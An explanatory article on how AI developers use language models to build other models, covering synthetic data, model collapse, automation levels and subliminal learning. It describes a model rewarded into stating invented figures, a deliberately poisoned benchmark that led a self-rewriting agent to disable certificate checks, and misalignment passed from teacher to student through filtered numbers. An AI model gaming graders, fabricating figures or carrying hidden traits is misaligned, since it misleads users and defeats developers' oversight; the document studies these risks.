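# Using language models to build AI models: practice, evidence and risks

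## Where language models enter the making of other models

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Building one involves collecting text, writing examples, marking answers and writing code, and until a few years ago people did nearly all of this work. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now give a growing share of it to the language models they already have. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading companies use their own best models to build better ones, often before the public gets access to them. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

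Some observers see the use of language models to build other models as the start of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at a rising pace. Others see it as a useful but rather ordinary change, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how developers make a model.

### From raw text to a released model

AI research and development is the research and engineering that produces new AI models. The development pipeline includes the steps of data, pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and evaluation, together with the code behind them.

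Training data is mostly text from the web, and much of what a web crawl collects is junk. Developers used to clean it with hand-written rules, such as dropping pages with too few sentences. Many now use a model to judge the pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset, researchers had Meta's Llama 3 rate pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on those ratings to score the rest. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filtering raised scores by 12 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, and by 24 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The survey also covers Craw4LLM, a method in which a model picks which links to crawl. It achieved over 95 percent of the performance of an ideal selection while fetching 21 percent of the pages. Models can also write or rewrite training text themselves,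 and the result is called synthetic data.

Pretraining produces a model from the text. The network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to make the right prediction slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is poor at following instructions. Another language model can monitor the training run for crashes, but it influences this step mainly through the data.

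Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. People once wrote most of those answers, but now a language model often writes them. The model that produces the training data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. The teacher may be a larger model, an older model, or an earlier version of the student.

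In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs without being given the right answers, a program or another model scores each one, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored high. An output, or a chain of actions if the task takes many steps, is called a rollout, and its score is the reward signal. An ordinary program can often score a sum or a piece of code by checking the result. It can't check whether an explanation is clear, so developers ask another language model to grade it, a technique they call "LLM-as-a-judge". Toner and colleagues found this technique in use at massive scale for grading solutions, filtering data and safety training. Models also build environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning. One company employee at the workshop described using internal tools to generate around a thousand new environments, far more than he could have made alone.

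The reward signal warrants more suspicion than the other parts, because training pushes the model towards higher scores whether or not those scores reflect what the developers intended. When they don't, the model can become misaligned, meaning that its behaviour or aims conflict with the developers' intentions.

During evaluation, developers test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and probe it for dangerous behaviour. Here too, a language model may write the tests or grade the answers. The results help the company decide whether to release the model, train it further or drop it. Once released, the model can also be used to help build its successor.

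All of this work depends on code and experiments. Toner and colleagues divide the labour between research engineers and research scientists. Engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running, fix bugs and build datasets. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing power. A coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input, can do a good deal of the engineering and some of the science. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, and that an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic still reports a large gap between Claude and people in choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust.

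### How one faulty rule could travel

In an invented example, a company wants its model to answer science questions precisely. An engineer writes a scoring rule for a grader model but doesn't tell it to check whether figures are true. The rule gives up to eight points for a clear and relevant answer, plus two if the answer includes an exact figure.

During reinforcement learning, the model gets a question about the depth of an obscure lake. Some rollouts state that the depth is unknown and score seven. Others are just as clear but add an unsupported figure, "11.4 metres", and score nine. Training reinforces the second kind, so after enough such questions the model gives a figure even when it has no basis for one.

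The company then evaluates the model by marking its test answers with the same rule, so the score goes up and the fault looks like progress. An employee who looked up twenty of the figures would catch the fault, but if nobody does, the company releases the model with it.

The company then uses that model as a teacher to write a hundred thousand sample answers for fine-tuning the next model, the student. Those answers contain the made-up figures. If the engineer notices the bad rule at this point, deleting it won't fix the student, which trained only on text that the rule had already shaped.

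The habit can also spread by indirect routes. The company may ask the same model to rate web pages for pretraining, and the model may favour pages full of numbers, though whether a habit in writing carries over into judging is uncertain and probably varies. A coding agent that needs a grader for a new project may copy the old rule from the codebase, and a reviewer model may pass the copy because it matches code that people had approved before. Users also post the answers online, where the next crawl collects them.

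Any of these steps can fail, and a decent spot check would stop several, but something close to this has happened in an experiment. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of rewriting. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in its benchmark that used self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The rewriting agent then added a standing instruction to skip the check that a web connection leads to the right server. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The experiment shows that a fault can persist in later versions after its source has been removed. It does not measure how often such faults arise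 by accident or survive the training of a large model, because the experimenters poisoned the benchmark on purpose and the fault spread through written instructions.

### Good's argument and what came after

The idea of machines that build better machines is much older than language models. The British mathematician I. J. Good developed it in talks in 1962 and 1963. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was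 docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms people at everything. Today's practice started with models that could do a few parts of the work of building a model, and his argument gives little basis for estimating how fast progress goes between those two points.

The term "recursive self-improvement" came later, and all of this early work was theoretical. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings from 2001 and 2007 with describing it as improvement in a system's ability to improve, rather than in its skill at a task. The strictest version was Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from the same years, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial.

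Developers first used language models to build other models as a way to save human labour. In December 2022 researchers at Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. A model then judges which of two answers is better, and its judgements serve as feedback for reinforcement learning. Self-Instruct, published by another group the same month, starts with a small set of tasks written by people and has a model write many more, with answers, for fine-tuning.

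Language models were next used to write code. Anthropic reports that its staff were copying short snippets from a chatbot in 2023, that agents were editing whole files by 2025, and that by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

### Epoch AI's scale of automation

"AI helps build AI" can mean anything from spell-checking to AI development without human staff, so it helps to distinguish degrees of automation. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, proposes a way to do this. The research group's paper borrows its method from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The three researchers listed over sixty tasks at a frontier AI company, in six categories, and rated how far current AI automates each one.

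| Rating | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing; the work itself does not change |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does "large chunks under close human direction"; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
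| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task "end to end from a high-level ask"; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

The step from 3 to 4 matters most for current practice. In the invented grader example, when AI collaborates, the engineer decides what the scoring rule should reward, asks a model to draft the wording and code, and fits the parts together. When AI leads, the engineer asks for a grader for science answers and gets back a finished one with test results. The engineer could miss the two bonus points for a figure in either case, but when AI leads, no person has had to think about them, and catching them depends entirely on how carefully the engineer reads the grader before approving it.

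Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and says it is hard to know which tasks AI would have to automate before progress accelerated sharply. The list also describes how people do research now, so it would miss advances that AI systems made by a quite different route. Still, the scale came into use quickly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic adopted it in September 2026 to measure its own research and development from internal records such as Slack messages, and found no measured area of work at level 5.

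### Assistance and full recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Full recursive self-improvement needs no human work. People use the term differently and often misunderstand one another as a result. Anthropic applies it to the full case, in which a system autonomously designs and develops its own successor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts any process in which AI helps with AI research and the better AI that results helps more. Pu and colleagues require the system to also revise the procedure by which it improves, though people may still approve the changes.

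*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that more AI participation in AI development does not by itself demonstrate a sustained feedback loop. It also notes that a loop need not be one program rewriting itself, and can run through agents, people, automated graders and data centres together. A company could be at level 4 on every task in Epoch AI's list and still find each new model no better at research than the last. Feedback can also occur without such extensive automation. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) describes A-Evolve-Training, a loop of sorts that produced modest gains. The system spent four rounds tuning a 30-billion-parameter language model and used each round's results to change how it ran the next.

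Acceleration is the usual measure of whether using models to build other models speeds up progress. It is the pace of capability progress divided by its pace in an earlier reference period, so an acceleration of two means that a year now brings what used to take two. Nobody outside the companies can calculate it with much confidence. In a RAND Corporation paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find no systematic reporting on how much of the work AI does or how many improvements trace back to its ideas. They also find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Companies put new models to work before announcing them, so this finding may not cover the newest systems in use.

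Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the whole prospect is "nonsense" because a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This seems a strong argument against a loop with no people in it, at least in the near future. It is weaker against a partial loop, because people can keep supplying the chips and the tests while AI does most of the work in between. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, expects a gradual handover in which there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

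If Blomquist is right, there will be no single moment to stop and decide how much of the research to hand over to AI. People decide one task at a time, and competition pushes them to hand over more each time. Toner and colleagues say that as this happens, people understand and control less of the research and have less time to react to what it produces.

Each handover of work from people to a language model raises four questions. Is the next model at least as good as it would have been if people had done the job? What errors does the handover introduce, and does anyone catch them before they reach the next model? Who still understands the result well enough to fix it? And who decides how far the handover goes: the engineer who approves the change, the company competing with its rivals, or a government with the power to set limits?

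## Model collapse: training each model on the last one's output

In the invented grader example, a fault passed from one teacher model to one student. If students then become teachers, errors can build up over many generations. This can happen even if nobody writes a bad rule, because every model reproduces its training data with small errors. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

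Model collapse became widely known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. In the early stage the paper describes, models lose the rare cases in the original data (the tails of the distribution). In the late stage, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

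### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then split that text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset, had it generate another dataset for the model after it, and so on. They ran the whole chain five times with different random seeds.

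The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's uncertainty about each next token is about the same as in a choice among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125M's perplexity on the Wikipedia text was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real data. Models trained on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse than that, but they still learned a good part of the task, so "collapse" is a rather strong word for the measured result.

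The decline is more obvious in the samples than in the numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but recognisable text about architecture. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Across the whole dataset, later models' normal output narrowed towards text that the original model rated as very probable. They also made new errors, writing more text that the original model would practically never have produced.

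In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data. Performance got only slightly worse, which matters for the later debate.

Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and that each generation of training data contains a thousand sentences. On average one of them will mention the disease, but the chance that none does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If none does, a model that learns only from those sentences can't write about the disease, and neither can any of its successors. A topic that fills a tenth of the sentences is almost certain not to vanish in one generation, but its share still changes at random, and if it ever reaches zero it stays there. For this simple setting, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the chain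 must end with one item repeated forever.

Sampling is one of three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identify. A model may also be too limited to represent the data, and training may miss the best fit the model could achieve. Generating the text with beam search probably made the collapse worse too. This method compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable, which favors common phrasings.

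### A normal distribution that shrinks

The simplest version of the process uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) instead of a neural network. The first distribution has mean μ and variance σ². Each round draws n samples from the latest distribution and fits a new normal distribution to them.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, meaning the value that makes the samples most probable, is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean x̄. Algebra relates it to the distances from the true mean:

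average of (xᵢ − x̄)² = average of (xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right equals σ² on average. The second is the squared error of the sample mean, which averages σ²/n, so the expected variance of the fit is σ² − σ²/n, or (1 − 1/n)σ². This is less than σ² because the sample mean lies in the middle of its own samples, closer to them than the true mean does.

The next round starts from the fitted distribution, so the same factor applies again, and after k rounds the expected variance is

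(1 − 1/n)ᵏ σ²

With 100 samples per round, about 37 percent of the original variance (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 rounds, and less than 1 percent remains after 500. With 10,000 samples per round, 99 percent remains after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in each round, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but a 10 percent fall followed by a 10 percent rise leaves 99 percent of the starting variance. The average across chains stays at 100 percent because the variance grows greatly in a few of them, while a typical chain with 100 samples per round has about 36 percent left after 100 rounds.

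More samples do help if their number keeps growing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves that the sample has to grow from round to round to prevent collapse, and faster than linearly if the estimates are unbiased. The formula above helps explain why. Each round removes a fraction 1/n of the variance, so the total loss stays small only if these fractions have a small sum. With 100 samples in the first round, 400 in the second, 900 in the third and so on, about 98 percent of the expected variance remains however many rounds follow.

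This can matter even when developers train on trillions of tokens. For a rare fact, the relevant n is the number of times the fact occurs in the entire dataset, which can be three or four.

### Adding generated data instead of replacing real data

In both the bell curve example and the first version of the *Nature* experiment, each generation discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't work this way. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and both real and generated text presumably accumulate in such datasets.

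They studied the difference in a linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples, whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². Each fitted model then labels T examples for the next round, with fresh noise added to the labels. The first model's error is E = σ²d/(T − d − 1), and the error of each later model depends on the data it trains on.

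| Training data in round n | Error in round n | Error in round 100 |
|---|---|---|
| T examples from the newest model only | E × n | 100 E |
| n × T examples, all from the newest model | E × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) | about 5.2 E |
| The T real examples plus all generated examples so far | E × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) | about 1.6 E |

In the last row, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times E. The noise that enters in round i affects only 1/i of the data at that point, so it shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. These contributions add up to a finite total, whereas in the other rows the total grows without limit.

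The two results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about whether the original data stays in every training set. The middle row shows that even with a larger dataset, the error still climbs slowly if all of the data comes from the latest model.

Small language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a 9-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and measured its loss, or prediction error. With replacement, the loss rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. With accumulation, it fell from 1.82 to 1.74 by the fourth generation. When they made the models stick more closely to their most probable words, the loss under replacement reached 9.85 by the tenth generation, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

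GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was itself synthetic. Keeping that first dataset in the training data still protected the models. The protection was weaker for images. An image model trained on accumulated pictures of faces slowly got worse, and details such as glasses largely disappeared from the faces it generated.

Later theory partly supports both camps. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse for a broad class of maximum-likelihood models, even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero, as long as the number of samples per round grows modestly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs cases where its standard assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast, even though the real data is kept.

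Although the error in the linear model is bounded, the first round still gives the best result. Every generated example after it makes the result slightly worse, because generated labels contain no information that the real ones lacked. If synthetic data is at best nearly harmless, as this model implies, it is hard to explain why anyone would pay for it.

### Why developers use generated text anyway

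Developers pay for synthetic training data in large quantities. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens that the data company DatologyAI generated for a family of open models. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens were rewritten web text. The largest model in the family trained on 17 trillion tokens in total.

Rewriting existing text explains much of the gap between theory and practice. In the linear setting studied in theory, a model generates new labels from what it has already learned. A model that rewrites a web page receives the page as input, so the new version can keep facts the model never learned. The new version may also be far easier to learn from than the original.

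In the largest comparison, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbook-style chapters, which a model wrote from a few keywords, gave notably worse results when used alone. This fits the theory fairly well, since a chapter written from keywords depends much more on what the generating model already contains than rephrased text does.

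In these tests the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 percent, while for textbooks it was often below 5 percent in the smaller runs. Text from a generator with 8 billion parameters worked better than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a 70-billion-parameter generator worked no better than text from the 8-billion one, and sometimes worse.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, found a much higher optimal share of synthetic data. They rewrote web pages as tutorials, tables, maths problems and lists of questions and answers, trained models on different shares of this text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. The model trained only on web text scored 13.8. Every synthetic share from 10 to 90 percent gave a higher score, with a peak of 16.8 at 60 to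 80 percent. Training on rewritten text alone was worse than mixing it with web text. Training only on tutorials gave a score of 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half of the data was web text.

The disagreement between 30 percent and 60 to 80 percent probably comes from what each study measured. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict mostly ordinary text, which rewritten documents displace in the training data. Many of the Hugging Face benchmarks consist of questions, and a page rewritten as questions and answers is direct practice for them. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that matches the format of the test. On some tests of everyday common sense, their models did worse than models trained on plain web text. The studies also used different web text. Kang's team compared against an unfiltered crawl, so part of their speed-up may come from cleaning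 up low-quality text.

The Hugging Face experiments also show how variety can disappear in a single round. When asked to turn pages into maths problems, Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs. A model called SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68 percent of cases, but its text made better training data. In a sample of 10,000, Qwen 3 began 7,619 outputs with the same word, whereas SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues call Qwen 3's repetition "template collapse". A quality check that scores each document separately would have rated Qwen 3's text higher, even though it was worse for training.

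Synthetic text helps most where real text is scarce. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) studies a small model with only 200 million real tokens to train on. Adding simple rephrasings gave the same loss as a baseline with 1.48 times as much real data, and the best variant matched a baseline with 1.80 times as much.

Some developers drop web text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained on it beats the same model trained on web data by double digits. But in the Hugging Face comparison, SYNTH scored 10.0 against 13.8 for the best web dataset. The two tests measure different things, and both used models far smaller than the leading ones. SYNTH shows that a usable small model can be trained without a web crawl, though the corpus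 still depends on text that people wrote for Wikipedia.

### Can one percent do harm?

Against these gains there is a striking theoretical result. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, show that a synthetic share as low as 1 percent can stop a model from improving with more data. In their linear model, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic labels deviate from the real ones. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second does not, so it sets a floor.

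The floor depends on the square of the share, so the 1 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds. If σ² and c² both equal 1, a 1 percent share gives a floor of 0.0001, which becomes the larger term only above 10,000 examples per input. A 30 percent share gives a floor of 0.09, which becomes the larger term at about 11 examples per input. The result is also compatible with the finding that error stays bounded when data accumulates, because a bounded error need not fall to zero.

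This result is harder to reconcile with the gains from rephrasing. The explanation seems to be that Dohmatob and colleagues count any data as synthetic if it deviates from the distribution on which they test the model. By that definition a raw web crawl is synthetic too, because it is full of menus, spam and broken sentences. Replacing some of it with rewritten text can therefore lower the floor on the loss. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated their results to unlimited data and model size, nearly every mixture with generated text had a lower predicted loss than the web crawl alone.

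Dohmatob and colleagues also ran a test with small language models and generated children's stories. When a moderate share of the training data was synthetic, adding more data improved the models more slowly. The researchers predicted that this improvement would eventually plateau. Kang and colleagues tested only a single round of training on generated text, so their results can't show what happens after many.

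### Filtering by a checker

A checker can add information that the generating model lacks. If a program runs each piece of generated code and discards whatever fails, the surviving examples contain information about which code works. But checkers also make mistakes, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated training with an imperfect one, again in linear regression. Filtering can make the next model strictly better in the short term, depending on how many examples the model generates, how strict the checker is and how biased it is.

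Over many rounds the bias matters most. According to *Grounded Scaling* (2026), checkers "relocate" collapse rather than eliminate it, because the training data drifts towards outputs the checker rates highly. The paper also calculates that eventual performance falls short of what the checker reports by at most C√(2ε), where ε measures the gap between the checker's judgements and the truth, and C is the maximum reward. With a maximum reward of 1, even a gap of 0.02 allows a shortfall of 0.2. Developers can estimate the gap by testing the checker on difficult examples with known answers.

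In practice, the decline can be quick. *Spend Wisely* (2025) tested models trained repeatedly on their own outputs, which were filtered by a reward model (a model trained to score answers). When each round used the same amount of data, performance rose and then fell despite the filter. When the amount grew each round, performance mostly kept rising, though some runs declined after very long fine-tuning. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' theoretical finding that growing samples are necessary.

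### Nemotron 3.5 Super

NVIDIA documents its synthetic data unusually well. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes an open model with 120 billion parameters and an effort to improve its performance in Indian languages, many of which have little text online.

NVIDIA used the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 to translate English documents, mostly from a cleaned web crawl, into twelve languages. Gemma then scored each translation against its source from 0 to 100, and translations that scored at least 75 went into the dataset. Gemma rewrote the others using the source and a list of the errors, then scored them again, and NVIDIA kept only those that passed. For ten more languages, a specialised translation model called Bodhan-MT translated the documents and Gemma judged the results. People reviewed only samples, to improve the prompts and checks. The resulting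 dataset contains about 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 languages.

NVIDIA used only a tiny part of this to train the model itself. The additional training ran for 100 billion tokens, with 10 percent Indian-language text, both generated and natural, and 90 percent from the earlier mixture. Scores on five Indian-language benchmarks rose by between 5.0 and 9.8 percentage points, and NVIDIA found no losses in English. The report doesn't separate the effect of the generated text from that of the natural text. In trials with the smaller Lightning model, raising the Indian-language share to 20 and then 30 percent improved scores further, but each increase added less than the one before.

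Other models wrote much of the fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3.5 Super. Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced worked solutions in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote proofs, and GLM-5.2 solved programming problems. The base model had also learned to imitate the predictions of a larger NVIDIA model, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) shows that this larger model had trained partly on text from Qwen3. Nemotron 3.5 Super is therefore a few generations into a series of models trained partly on earlier models' output. Each of these models also trained on a great deal of natural text, the condition that kept the error bounded in Gerstgrasser's linear model.

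In a trial on another Nemotron model, generated questions and answers from the earlier data raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9, but the average mathematics score hardly changed. NVIDIA had used the training questions of many public benchmarks as seeds, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format.

The weakest point in the translation work is that Gemma judged its own output for the twelve main languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* acknowledges that Gemma may favour its own translations. If Gemma misunderstands a Tamil idiom when translating, it may well misunderstand it again when judging and give the faulty translation a high score. NVIDIA used a firmer check for some of its image and video data, keeping only runs in which the tools had worked and the final answer matched a known one. Even a perfect judge of single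 documents would struggle to catch faults that show up only across thousands of them, such as the creature words that spread through OpenAI's models, or traits that pass from teacher to student through seemingly unrelated data.

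## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from the teacher model that generated its training data, even though the data has no apparent connection to the trait. For example, a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers generated by a model with that preference. Subliminal learning can add a trait in a single round of training, whereas model collapse removes rare cases over many generations, and the data can pass every check of its content. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first described the effect in July 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

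### The owl experiment

The experiment starts with two copies of the same model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers make one copy the teacher by giving it a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each conversation. The prompt says that owls are the teacher's favourite animal.

The researchers then ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers. A program throws out any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The other copy, the student, trains on the remaining requests and replies, but is never given the instruction about owls. Afterwards, they ask the student fifty differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

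*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models in Cloud's experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Preferences also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning on maths problems.

Cloud and colleagues also tested whether a harmful trait could be passed on, not just a fondness for owls. They fine-tuned a teacher model until it behaved badly across many subjects, had it write numbers, and removed the numbers with negative associations. Students trained on the remaining numbers became misaligned too.

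*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the numbers contain a code for the trait. With such a code, a cat-loving teacher might write more nines, for instance, because cats are said to have nine lives. When Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to find the trait in the data, the models failed, and shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect.

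Hadley and Gultepe also tested directly whether meaningful associations carry the trait. If they do, random noise in the model's weights should obscure them and weaken the transfer. They added noise to two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same noisy copy of each as both teacher and student. The transfer got stronger, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. So accidental quirks in the weights probably carry much of the trait, and a student can pick it up only if it has the same quirks.

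This fits the most important restriction on the effect, that it mostly fails when teacher and student come from different base models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a blog post by Draganov and colleagues, describes partial exceptions in which positive sentiment about Stalin, Ronald Reagan and New York City was transferred between model families through normal-looking text. But Gisler and colleagues point out that the text still contained associations with the subject after filtering, which a careful reader could have found.

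### The theorem about a shared start

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the shared base model matters. It assumes that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that a little fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights by Δ. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any data, that step can't, to first order, move the student's weights in the opposite direction to Δ.

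Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the proof. Small changes in the weights change the outputs roughly in proportion. Let J be the matrix that records how strongly each output on this data responds to each weight. The gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's is then about

JΔ

A gradient step that shrinks the squared gap changes the student's weights by

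δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive step size. To find out whether the student has moved the teacher's way, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the products:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for this data. The argument doesn't depend on what the data is about. The usual loss for language models gives the squares different weights, but the sum still can't be negative.

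This does not guarantee that the student picks up any particular trait. Suppose a model has two weights, and fine-tuning has raised both by 0.1 in the teacher. Suppose also that the numbers it writes depend on twice the first weight minus the second. That quantity is then 0.1 higher in the teacher than in the student. With η = 0.1, training raises the student's first weight by 0.02 and lowers its second by 0.01. Overall the student has moved towards the teacher, but if the preference for owls depended only on the second weight and rose with it, the student's preference would now be slightly weaker.

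The guarantee applies to the trait itself if the teacher acquired it through a small gradient step that trained for it. Δ then points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so any step with a positive component along Δ also strengthens the trait, again to first order.

The proof assumes that the teacher and student start from the same point. If the student starts elsewhere, the gap between their outputs reflects every difference between the two models, and the student's response to it may be unrelated to Δ. The proof also covers only the first step of fine-tuning, which takes many steps, and J changes along the way. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, students at first learned more as the teacher moved further from the starting point, then learned less once it had moved very far.

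They also show that a shared start isn't enough, because the teacher's fault must also affect the outputs that the student copies. They trained small networks to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student copied only the teacher's outputs for digits. A narrow network with one hidden layer passed on about 41 percent of the confusion, while two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, passed on practically none.

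The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher has the same weights as the student and only the prompt differs. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) partly close this gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Adding such a vector amounts to changing a constant inside the network, which brings the prompted teacher much closer to the case in the theorem.

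Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Removing the student's vector after training eliminated more than half, but not all, of its new behaviour.

The same idea helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Steering vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the original model favour those animals, and student models didn't acquire those preferences either. The idea is also consistent with the failure of traits to transfer between different base models. Vectors from OLMo, an open model, made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Alibaba's Qwen had generated.

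### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Few developers train models on lists of random numbers, but many train them on rewritten text, so Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model can pass on a preference purely through its choice of words.

Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, including one about how microscopes magnify objects. GPT-4.1 nano, acting as the teacher with a system prompt about loving a particular animal, paraphrased each sentence many times under strict instructions to keep the meaning. Another model scored the paraphrases for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words related to the animal. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and a control copy on paraphrases by a teacher with no system prompt.

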